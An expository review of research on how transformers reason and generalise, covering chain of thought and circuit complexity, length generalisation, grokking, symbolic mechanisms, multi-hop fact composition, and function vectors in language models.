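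Nadgir and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on 50,000 equation problems. The version that wrote the equation after every operation solved 97.3% of new problems. The version that wrote only the operations solved 58.7%, barely more than the 56.4% solved by a version trained to answer immediately. So a chain of thought helped little here unless it recorded the state of the equation.

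The version that wrote every equation also relied on what it wrote. When the researchers inserted an equation from a different problem into its solution, it tended to simplify the inserted equation instead. Its correct answers almost always came with correct steps. In the operations-only version, 16.6% of correct answers followed an incorrect derivation, so that version evidently did not get all its answers from the written steps.

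But the more accurate model, which wrote every equation, was also more fragile. In another test, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's next operation with a random one, such as adding 5 to both sides. This leaves the solution unchanged, and a competent solver would just undo it. With 30% of steps replaced, the model that wrote every equation got 190 problems right, compared with 428 for the operations-only model. A plausible explanation from the graph picture is that a random operation can lead to equations unlike any in the training data, for instance with awkward fractions, where the model has no reliable next step. The model's step-by-step method therefore didn't work for every valid equation. Its accuracy also dropped markedly on problems needing more than 12 operations, the maximum in its training data, even though the theory suggests that known steps should chain further.

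In a second task, models had to track where the characters in a story believed objects were. Models that restated the relevant facts after each event answered 86.6% of questions correctly. Models that wrote a running commentary of similar length, without the full state, answered 43.8% correctly, so the benefit did not come from length alone.

Nadgir and colleagues tested whether larger models reason locally on ordinary problems by restricting the attention of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B to the question and a short window of recent tokens. Qwen3-14B kept 75% of its normal accuracy with a window of 70 tokens on GSM8K (school arithmetic), 400 on MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and 900 on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), although its correct solutions averaged more than 990, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. With the same number of tokens chosen at random from its earlier reasoning, it kept only 0%,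 2% and 27% of its normal accuracy.

The comparison with random tokens is less informative than it looks, because a model without access to the words it has just written will struggle to finish even a sentence. The window can also give the model more information than its size suggests, since the vectors of recent tokens can carry information from earlier tokens outside it. And the model always had access to the question, whereas the theorems assume that the last c tokens are enough. Still, much of the reasoning on these benchmarks seems to need only the question and the most recent part of the working.

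### What one pass can compute

A transformer's depth limits how many steps it can chain in one pass. A longer input does not raise that limit, because it gives each layer more tokens to process in parallel but adds no layers.

Theorists describe this limit using circuits of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with "and", "or", "not" and majority-vote gates, provided the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) reviews earlier proofs that a transformer that answers immediately cannot solve any problem outside TC⁰, even if its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length.

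Many problems that require sequential steps probably lie outside this class. Examples include deciding whether a route connects two points in a network and simulating an arbitrary finite-state machine, which reads symbols one at a time and updates its state by a fixed rule. This claim depends on conjectures in complexity theory that most specialists believe but nobody has proved.

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a chain of thought adds for an input of n tokens:

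| Intermediate tokens | Problems the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most those a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Include simulating any finite-state machine |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly those a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The gains come from the model using the text it writes as memory. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t tokens. Their construction assumes an idealised form of attention and a slight change to how the model rescales its vectors. Li and colleagues obtained a related result for transformers with finite precision, according to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026).

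All of these results concern what a model could achieve with some setting of its parameters. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead studied what an already trained model can do without its chain of thought. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit can reach on it. Replacing the chain with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content, such as filler tokens, keeps accuracy at or below the ceiling, however the model was trained.

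Their main test case is like following five cups through a long series of shuffles. The possible shuffles are the 60 members of a mathematical group called A₅, and the task is to find the single shuffle that has the same effect as the whole series. Under a standard conjecture, a transformer with a fixed number of layers that answers without writing intermediate results can do no better on long inputs than guessing, which is right 1 time in 60. He and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to write the running result after every shuffle, and these solved inputs of every length tested, up to 128. Their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the running results. Models trained without running results did well only on short inputs, though adding layers let them handle longer ones.

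Erasing the chain of thought lowered open reasoning models' accuracy on MATH-500 and the AIME competition problems by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain did. Nobody knows the ceilings of these benchmarks, so the drop shows only that these models depend on their chains, and another model might not need one. The sentence-shuffle result is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because a finished chain often states the answer.

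This gives some support to Chollet's view that models answering in one go face a limit, but the cause here is depth, not interpolation. The limit would apply even to a model that had learned the rule perfectly, and it matters only when a problem has more dependent steps than the model has layers. Two-step recall, such as finding the capital of the country that contains the Alhambra, needs far fewer steps than a modern model has layers.

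### Which rules extend to longer inputs

A transformer that can represent a rule may still fail to learn it from examples. A convenient way to check is to train a model on short inputs and test it on longer ones, because a model that has learned the procedure should be able to carry it out on both.

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) used RASP, a programming language designed to match a transformer's operations, to try to predict when this happens. RASP has no loops, and each line of a program corresponds to at most one layer. Zhou and colleagues defined a version called RASP-L that leaves out operations they expected to be hard to learn, especially arithmetic on token positions. They conjectured that a transformer will probably extend a task to longer inputs if one short RASP-L program solves it at every length and the training data are varied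 enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training lengths. This resembles the minimum description length principle, with program length measured in a language suited to transformers.

Their experiments fitted the conjecture well. Models handled inputs longer than those they were trained on in four tasks with short programs: counting from one number to another, finding the most common item in a list, sorting, and copying a sequence with no repeated tokens. They failed to do so in addition, copying with repeated tokens, and parity, which asks whether the number of 1s in a string is even. Copying is easier when every token is unique, because a model can find the token it has just written in the original and copy the one after it. That method fails in "a b a a b", where "a" is sometimes followed by "b" and sometimes by "a", so the model has to keep track of its exact position.

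Zhou and colleagues then changed the format of the difficult tasks so that shorter programs would solve them. For addition, they labelled the digit positions and had the model write the answer from right to left, so that each carry depended on what it had just written. Most models trained on sums of more than 40 digits then solved 50-digit sums perfectly, including those with the longest possible carries. Parity also became learnable once the model wrote a running record of whether the count so far was odd or even. But the scratchpad they tried for finding the most common item required a more complicated program than the original task, and accuracy fell.

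Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, using a related language called C-RASP, whose programs work mainly by counting. To decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s, a program counts each and compares the totals, which works at any length. C-RASP programs can also add and subtract counts, but Huang and colleagues proved that none can solve parity, which requires telling whether an arbitrary count is even.

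Huang and colleagues considered an idealised learner that fits every input up to length n/2 and prefers transformers that are simple by a particular measure. If a C-RASP program exists for the task, this learner will be correct on inputs up to length n once n is large enough. The theorem does not establish how large n must be, and ordinary training neither covers every short input nor follows exactly this preference. The predictions nevertheless held when the researchers trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols from 17 simple formal languages and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. The models succeeded on the 13 languages that have a C-RASP program and failed on the other four. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same division with training strings of up to 200 symbols and test strings of up to 500.

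More data or a larger model may not help with the tasks models fail. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) points to growing evidence that data and model size are often not the deciding factors.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared C-RASP with six other theories on a common set of tasks. C-RASP correctly predicted 13 of 16 outcomes when small transformers were tested on inputs up to eight times longer than in training, more than any other theory. Two of its errors were predictions that transformers would find it easy to check whether brackets nested to a limited depth were balanced. The third was a prediction that a lookup task would be hard, made because C-RASP treats attention as a plain average and leaves out a head's ability to search for particular content. Across the theories, predictions of failure were more reliable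 than predictions of success, since training may never find a transformer that could solve the task in principle.

Small transformers learned the same lookup task, in which they find an earlier occurrence of a token and return what followed it. But when they had to use the result of one lookup as the input to another, they failed as the inputs grew, even with training examples of the same length. Most of the theories had predicted that combining lookups this way would be easy. Altabaa and colleagues also tested five pretrained language models with their written reasoning switched off. On inputs of size 128, the models between them passed only 2 of 17 tasks. Composition in one pass is therefore possible in principle but can be hard to learn, at least for long inputs and small models.

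Transformers still have difficulty with length when they write out their steps. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) review earlier experiments and note that accuracy often falls sharply when chains of thought grow longer than those in the training data. They also prove that, under the same kind of idealised learning and with a fixed vocabulary, the guarantee of generalising to longer inputs still covers only problems in TC⁰. A chain of thought lets a transformer represent solutions to far more problems, but the transformer may not learn them in a form that works at greater lengths.

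Whether a learned step carries over depends partly on how the text presents it. A model can struggle to find the right place in a long text, or the latest value of something that has changed several times. Kraus and colleagues addressed the first problem by giving each position its own label, and the second by recording each change, such as "1 → 0", instead of just the new value. The model can then recover the current value by comparing the number of changes in each direction. With an unlimited supply of labels, the guarantee extends to anything a Turing machine can compute. In experiments, transformers trained on parity problems of up to length 30 handled length 60 when their chains recorded changes, but not when they used ordinary chains. Labels also helped three pretrained language models on longer problems without further training.

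### What "mere interpolation" can mean

Critics sometimes dismiss the success of neural networks on new inputs as mere interpolation. In one dimension, interpolation means staying within the range of the training examples. If they range from 0 to 10, then 7 is interpolation and 12 is extrapolation. In more dimensions, the range is usually replaced by the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. A new point counts as interpolation if it lies inside the hull and as extrapolation otherwise.

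Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that by this definition, modern networks almost never interpolate. As a rough calculation, suppose there are 1,000 training points, each consisting of 1,000 independent numbers. A new point has a 2 in 1,001 chance of setting a new high or low for any one number, but about an 86% chance of doing so for at least one of the 1,000, which is enough to put it outside the hull. Most of the remaining points are outside too, because the hull fills only a small part of the box bounded by the highest and lowest training values.

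A 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi implies that, for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, interpolation becomes likely only when there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points. At 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion. If the same formula applied to the 4,096 dimensions of Gaperon's residual stream, the number of training points needed would have more than 600 digits.

Even after a network has turned complicated data into a simpler internal space, new inputs may not fall between old ones. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with an image network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they used 10 of the network's 512 internal dimensions, 90% of ImageNet's test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 30 dimensions, only 1% did. Whether new inputs fall inside the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space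 that contains the data. That dimension can be high even when the data vary in only a few ways, because a curve can wind through many dimensions.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already pointed out that high-dimensional generalisation requires extrapolation in this sense, even when new data come from the training distribution. However, a point outside the hull can still be quite close to it. *Over-parameterization* (2022) found that test images lay outside the training hull even in a 64-dimensional internal space, but described the extent of the extrapolation as "significant yet limited".

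Balestriero and colleagues concluded that whether a new point falls inside the convex hull of the training data is a poor guide to whether a model will generalise. This rules out one version of the "mere interpolation" argument, but it doesn't refute Chollet, whose idea of moving between neighbouring programs need not involve straight-line averages. For example, if the training points lie on a circle, a new point on the arc between two of them is outside their hull, although most people would say it lies between them. Anyone who uses "interpolation" in this looser sense has to define "between" and explain why a model limited to such interpolation could not follow a rule.

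The ten-stage problem shows that the geometric definition of extrapolation has little to do with following rules. Each solution can be written as ten digits, with 0 for the first result at a stage and 1 for the second, so the 1,024 solutions are the corners of a ten-dimensional cube. Because no corner of a cube is an average of other corners, every unseen solution counts as an extrapolation, even for a learner that already has all 36 transitions and only needs to combine them.

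## Experiments on small models trained from scratch

Researchers who train a small model from scratch know which test questions are new to it, because they generate all the data and choose which examples to hold back. They can also change one property of the data, retrain the model and see the effect. Models in some of these experiments learned a rule that works on every input, while others scored almost perfectly without learning such a rule.

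### Addition on a dial

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a clock with 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112. Sums wrap round after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

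The model soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data), so at that stage it was memorising. Its accuracy on unseen pairs then rose to nearly 100% at around epoch 10,000. A late jump like this is called grokking.

Inside the finished model, Nanda and colleagues found a procedure based on trigonometry. The model represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then combines the two inputs using these identities:

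cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Turning through both angles gives the point for the result, and sums wrap round because a full turn leads back to the start. The model then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct.

With a single value of k, some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one, so the model adds up scores for five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For example, an answer 8 too high scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.99 at k = 35. If all five count equally, the correct answer totals 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

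Ablation confirmed that the model relies on this procedure. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made predictions much worse, while keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also replaced 433 of the model's 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas without changing its accuracy. The model had therefore learned a real algorithm, although it was tested only on new pairings of the 113 numbers it had seen in training.

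Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could follow how it developed during training. For the first 1,400 epochs, the model only memorised. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the trigonometric circuit grew, but performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. That performance jumped between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorised solution faded. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters during training, seems to have driven the change, because the algorithm works with smaller parameters than memorisation requires. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the models did not grok. With enough training data, they generalised without the delay.

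*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the wave patterns to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some parts of a network happen to start out well placed for the task.

### Why larger models may memorise first

Grokking also depends on the size of the model. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye trained two-layer transformers of many widths on half of all modular division problems. The smallest models learned neither the training problems nor the rule. Somewhat larger ones generalised without delay, and even larger ones grokked, memorising the training problems first and generalising later.

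Models generalised immediately even when their estimated capacity was well above what they needed to memorise all the answers. Song and Ye explain this by comparing how long memorising and generalising each take. To time memorisation separately, they trained models on random answers containing the same amount of information as the real ones. The time depended almost entirely on f, the fraction of the model's capacity that the answers would fill, and was roughly 12 × e^(11.1f) epochs. That is about 37 epochs when the answers would fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 when they would fill half. Larger models therefore memorise the same answers faster. They also generalise faster, but this time falls less steeply with size, so beyond a certain size memorisation happens first.

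Across ten primes, the size at which the two times crossed closely tracked the size at which grokking began, though grokking typically began at about 32% fewer parameters than predicted. Song and Ye extrapolated their formulas to predict that above a prime of about 168, no size of model would grok in every run. Some size did so at 173, 181 and 191, all within the estimate's margin of error, but none did at 193, 197 or 199. The results therefore support the idea of a race better than they support the exact formulas, which need recalibrating whenever the training settings change.

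### A rule about sameness

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) taught small models rules that are closer to logic, because they concern only which items are the same. In the prompt "cup fox cup hat pen", the first three words follow the pattern ABA, so the next word should be "hat". In "cup fox fox hat pen", they follow the pattern ABB, so the next word should be "pen". Li and Webb used arbitrary tokens and drew new ones for every prompt, so in the basic version of the task no token was a clue to the rule.

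They trained transformers of about 90 million parameters and looked for the rule in the models' internal activity. In an early layer, three attention heads linked the third token to its earlier match. These heads produced similar outputs for the same rule, even when the tokens differed. Later layers used these outputs to select the first or second token of the incomplete pattern as the answer.

To test whether the signal controls the answer, Li and Webb replaced it with the signal for the opposite rule. They averaged the model's activity at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts, and separately over 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. The difference between the two averages reflects the rule but no particular token. They then ran the model on another ABA prompt and, without changing the prompt's text, subtracted the ABA average and added the ABB average at the third token in every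 layer. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the model then gives the answer that the opposite rule requires.

A high flip rate is good evidence that the model represents the rule with a signal that works with any token, and that it uses this signal. A low flip rate is harder to interpret, because the model might represent the rule in a form that the averages don't capture.

Li and Webb varied the training data in four ways:

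| Change to the training data | Less varied data | More varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 200: near 0% flipped | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | 100%: near 0% | 0%: 98% |
| Number of tokens in the vocabulary | 50: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |

The flip rate was higher with greater variety in all four comparisons, but some are less informative than others. Models trained on 200 examples did not generalise at all, so their low flip rate is unsurprising. The ten rules involved patterns of five tokens, such as ABCBA, so pattern length changed along with the number of rules.

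The most telling comparison varied how strongly tokens were tied to roles. At the 100% level, half the tokens appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B. A model can then solve the task by learning which tokens are A and which are B, without comparing them. The flip rate fell from 98% to near zero as the tie strengthened, but accuracy on new prompts of the same kind stayed near its ceiling at every level.

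The difference did appear in accuracy when Li and Webb reversed the roles at test time, so that A tokens appeared as B and vice versa. Models trained with 100 tokens, all tied to roles, failed this test, but models trained with much larger vocabularies passed it even when every token had been tied to a role. Compression may explain this result, because the shortcut requires storing a role for every token, while comparing tokens requires about the same amount of stored information however many there are.

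Li and Webb took these measurements when accuracy first reached 95%. With vocabularies of 50 and 100 tokens, the flip rate rose sharply if training continued much longer, a delay that resembles grokking. With 50 tokens, they also compared their usual model with a smaller one of about 530,000 parameters. When accuracy levelled off, the smaller model's flip rate was already 96%, while the larger model's was 0%. The larger model reached high accuracy sooner, but its flip rate took about 6.5 times as long to rise. The race Song and Ye describe could explain this, since a larger model can learn the shortcut quickly.

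Li and Webb also trained multilayer perceptrons, simpler networks that consist only of layers of neurons and have no attention. These reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, so the transformer design was not necessary, but they needed about twice as many training steps as the transformers. Their flip rate also fell as tokens became tied to roles. In a second task, models read prompts such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and had to answer "tall". Both kinds of network again reached 100%, and tying tokens to roles lowered the transformer's rate to 44%.

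This behaviour is logic-like in that the models apply a rule by its form. However, choosing between two rules requires only a two-way internal switch, which is much less than a general ability to handle symbols. The models also developed only some of the symbolic attention heads that Yang and colleagues found in Llama.

### Facts that combine only in familiar settings

Logic-like behaviour also requires chaining, which proved harder for small transformers. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) used an invented world of 2,000 entities with 20 facts about each. The training data contained all 40,000 facts, along with many two-step conclusions. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" together imply that Barack's wife was born in 1964. Wang and colleagues drew these conclusions from only 95% of the facts, so the other 5%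 appeared in training only as single statements.

The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Up to that point, its accuracy on unseen conclusions had never exceeded 9.2%, even on those that combined facts from the 95%. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it got nearly all of those right. On conclusions that combined facts from the other 5%, its accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

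Patching revealed a likely reason. The model's lower layers find Michelle, and its upper layers then look up her year of birth. Each layer has its own parameters, so the upper layers can use a fact only if they store a copy of it. Training does not push them to store one unless the fact has served as the second step of some conclusion. With the 5% of facts, the model still identified the person in the middle, but it could not complete the chain because its upper layers did not contain the next fact.

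In this model, the output of one stored function could serve as the input to a second, but only if a copy of the second sat in a later layer than the first.

Wang and colleagues got a different result when they trained the same kind of model on a task without this constraint, comparing two entities by an attribute such as age. The model succeeded even with facts that had never appeared in a comparison, because it looked up both ages in the same lower layers before comparing them. In a harder version, the training data gave no values for some entities, only comparisons with others. The model inferred most of the missing values from these comparisons and correctly answered 99.3% of questions about pairs of entities without stated values, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

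The ratio of conclusions to facts in the training data determined how long the model took to generalise. With 18 conclusions for every fact, it reached 96.7% accuracy on new conclusions before it had fully fitted its training data. Adding more entities without changing this ratio did not have this effect.

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the failure in ordinary transformers of four and eight layers. It also tested the explanation with models that run the same four layers several times, so that every stored fact is available at every step. These looped models did combine facts that had appeared only singly in training. They first memorised the training data, then generalised to new conclusions from facts that had appeared in combinations during training, and only later to conclusions from facts that had not. The last stage took around 10,000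 epochs, compared with about 100 to fit the training data.

Kohli and colleagues found that looped models could also handle longer chains than those in their training data. After training on chains of up to 12 steps, the best models handled 19 steps if they ran their layers more times than in training. Too many repetitions made the answers worse, which limited how long the chains could get.

But *DiscoLoop* (2026) found that looped transformers still combine facts imperfectly, particularly outside the training distribution, even though the result of the first step is ready before the second loop begins. Where facts are stored therefore can't fully explain this problem. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes grokking as connecting memorised facts to a reasoning path that already exists, and reports that a grokked model may still not generalise to new facts as expected.

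All of these models had to answer in a single pass. A model that first writes "Michelle" can process that word from the first layer upwards, so it can use facts stored only in its lower layers. Chain of thought should therefore help with this failure, but whether a model can write the right steps for a combination it has never seen is a separate question.

### Chains of thought on new combinations

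Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, concluded that written reasoning is fragile outside the training distribution. They trained models to transform short strings of letters using two operations. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem required two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string before the answer.

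Models got the entire solution right every time on combinations from the training data. Zhao and colleagues then trained models on three of the four possible combinations and tested them on the fourth, which moves the first letter to the end twice. Only 0.01% of the solutions were fully correct. The models produced the right intermediate string, but their answers were nearly always wrong.

This is a clear failure to combine known steps, but the training data did little to encourage combining them. Whenever a training problem began by moving the first letter, the second operation was always the alphabet shift. A model could therefore learn to apply the shift at that point without reading the second instruction, and the result is what we would expect if it did. Nadgir and colleagues trained small transformers on graphs with many more transitions, and those models did learn to follow most unseen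 paths.

In another test, a model gave correct answers with incorrect reasoning. Zhao and colleagues trained it on the two different operations in one order and tested it on the reverse order. The model wrote the wrong intermediate string every time, apparently because it kept to the order it had learned. Its final answers were always right because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result.

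Models trained only on four-letter strings also gave no fully correct solutions for strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Models trained only on one-step problems failed on two-step problems, and vice versa. Inserting, deleting or replacing tokens in the prompt also lowered accuracy, but some of these changes damaged the string or the instructions, so they tested more than sensitivity to format.

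The models had failed on new combinations, but they quickly generalised to a missing combination after a little extra training in which examples of it made up only about 0.015% of the data. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that models depend on having seen similar patterns. It could equally mean that the models already had both operations and needed only a few examples to learn that they could be combined that way.

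Zhao and colleagues also proved a theorem that limits the test loss when the test data differ from the training data. If the loss on any example is at most B, the average test loss is at most the training loss plus 2BΔ, plus a term for sampling error. Δ measures how far the test distribution differs from the training distribution, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. When every test problem is a new combination, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, which is no restriction because the loss can never exceed B. The theorem is therefore consistent with failure on new combinations but is not evidence for it.

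### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model may also learn a rule that differs from the one researchers have in mind. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the simulated movements of planets in 10 million solar systems. The transformer predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict orbits by treating them as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to other problems. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the transformer had learned Newton's law or only how to predict orbits, as Kepler could.

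To test whether the transformer used Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues gave it some further training on the force acting on each planet. A model that already used the law should learn this easily, since the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them. The transformer's predictions were poor. The researchers then searched for a formula that would describe its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. They found a different nonsensical formula for each sample, including one that made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When they gave a comparison model the masses and relative positions directly, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

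Vafa and colleagues' more general method is to adapt a model to many small, artificial tasks and check how it extends what it has learned to new inputs. If two inputs describe the same situation, a model that has learned to represent that situation should treat them alike. They applied this test to the board game Othello. Models trained on lists of moves nearly always proposed legal ones, but did not consistently treat identical positions alike. When they trained a model to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong, yet the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The models seem to have learned enough about the board to predict legal moves, which was all their training required.

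The same may be true of the orbits. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' slight pull on one another, so each simulated planet followed an ellipse around its sun. Someone who could fit ellipses and keep track of time could predict the positions without knowing any law of force. The experiment shows that a model can predict accurately without having learned Newton's law, but the training data did little to favor that law over a good geometric description.

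Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied directly to Vafa and colleagues and traced part of the failure to the way they had turned positions into tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the model had to learn from scratch which tokens stood for neighbouring positions. Because it learned this only roughly, it could hardly calculate distances, let alone forces.

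Liu and colleagues gave their own models the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions a model could use. With 100 positions, probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the model's internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probes read the force better than the dimensions, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force. Under Newton's laws, the current and previous positions are in principle enough to determine the next.

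The model that fitted ellipses also made more accurate predictions, so training gave no advantage to Newton's law when a longer history was available. Liu and colleagues simplified the original task, and their probes show that information about the force was present but do not show that the model used it. Their results still make it unlikely that transformers are unable to represent the force.

### What carries over to large models

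An experiment on a small model can prove that something is possible. Nanda and colleagues' transformer is a counterexample to the claim that networks trained on examples can only retrieve stored answers or average them. Li and Webb's role test refutes the assumption that high accuracy on new examples of a familiar kind reveals how a model works. Neither conclusion depends on the models resembling ChatGPT.

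Conclusions about what large models usually do are much less certain. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which even small networks learned different circuits for the same addition task when the training settings changed. Nanda and colleagues warn that larger models have more circuits and use them for much harder tasks. Their own analysis of a single task took a great deal of manual work.

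The transformers that grokked were also trained on the same examples hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a large language model is typically trained on most of its text only a few times. Wang and colleagues' results with 18 conclusions per fact suggest that the right mix of data can make so much repetition unnecessary. But nobody controls that mix for every fact on the internet, so a large model's training text may include one fact in many different arguments and another only as a bare statement.

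It is also unclear whether a large model would learn shared rules or memorise examples first in the race that Song and Ye describe. Its training text as a whole far exceeds its capacity, which should favour shared rules. But the examples of any one narrow task may fill only a tiny part of that capacity, and in the small models memorisation came first under that condition. A large model might therefore learn a general rule for a common task and rely on memorised cases for a rare one.

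Zhao and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B further on their letter puzzles, and found similar failures on new combinations. This shows that a large model can pick up a narrow habit from narrow training data. It is weaker evidence about skills the model learned from varied text, where Li and Webb's results lead us to expect more general rules.

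## Locating stored functions inside trained language models

The training text of a large language model isn't designed as an experiment, so researchers have to search the trained model for stored functions. If a prompt selects a program, as Chollet's account holds, the model's internal activity should contain a signal that identifies the program and is separate from the input. In 2023, two groups independently found signals of roughly this kind.

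### Extracting a function vector

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a vector that makes a model carry out a particular task when it is added to the residual stream. The tasks included giving the opposite of a word, and the models included GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers with 16 attention heads each.

They first gave GPT-J prompts containing ten pairs such as "old, young", followed by a new word. The model had to work out the task from the examples, which researchers call in-context learning. They recorded the output of each of the 448 attention heads at the last token, just before the model answered, and averaged each head's output over 100 prompts. Averaging keeps what the prompts have in common and removes most of what is specific to any one word.

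To find the heads that identify the task, Todd and colleagues used patching. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "old" might be paired with "cold", and the model became less likely to answer correctly. They then ran the shuffled prompt again, replacing one head's output with its average from the proper prompts. The effect of head h is

effect(h) = P(correct answer, with h replaced) − P(correct answer, shuffled prompt alone)

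They averaged this over 18 tasks, with 25 shuffled prompts for each. The strongest head raised the probability of the correct answer by only about 0.05. The ten strongest heads were mostly in the early and middle layers, and they attended mainly to the answers in the examples. The function vector for antonyms is the sum of these ten heads' average outputs on antonym prompts. The vector for capital cities is the sum of the same ten heads' average outputs on prompts about capitals.

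Todd and colleagues gave the model a single word with no examples and added the vector at the last token after layer 9, about a third of the way through. GPT-J then produced the right antonym for 48.2% of words. Across six tasks, including translation into French and forming plurals, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only the words the model gets right when it sees ten examples, so they measure how much of the examples' effect the vector reproduces. Averaging the whole residual stream instead of selecting heads gave an accuracy of only 9.5% in GPT-J.

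Results varied widely across the six tasks in the average. In GPT-J, the capitals vector reached 83.2% and the past-tense vector 19.7%, while the vectors for synonyms and sentiment had little effect.

The vectors also worked in text unlike the original prompts. GPT-J rarely completes "When I think of the word x, it usually means" with the opposite of x, but with the antonym vector added, it did so 67.7% of the time. The vector also led it to give "erroneous" as a synonym for "correct". Todd and colleagues tested 20 different prompt layouts without examples. Accuracy averaged 40.0% with the vectors added, though it varied widely, compared with 6.2% for the unmodified model.

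Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took their vector directly from the residual stream. They used prompts of the form "small → big, fast →" and saved the activity at the final arrow. In another run, they replaced the activity at the arrow with this saved vector, whereas Todd and colleagues added theirs to the existing activity. Hendel and colleagues describe in-context learning as compressing the examples into one task vector, which then adjusts how the model handles the new input. How the vector forms is less clear, but *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt.

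### A reference to a function

Todd and colleagues show that a function vector for antonyms can't simply be a word2vec-style shift, which would add the same vector v to every word. If big + v = small, then small + v = big, because each word is the opposite of the other. Adding v twice would therefore change nothing, so v would be zero and the two words would have the same representation. Their vector for "next item" similarly turned Sunday into Monday and "z" into "a". A fixed shift can't produce such a cycle, because repeated steps in a straight line never return to the start.

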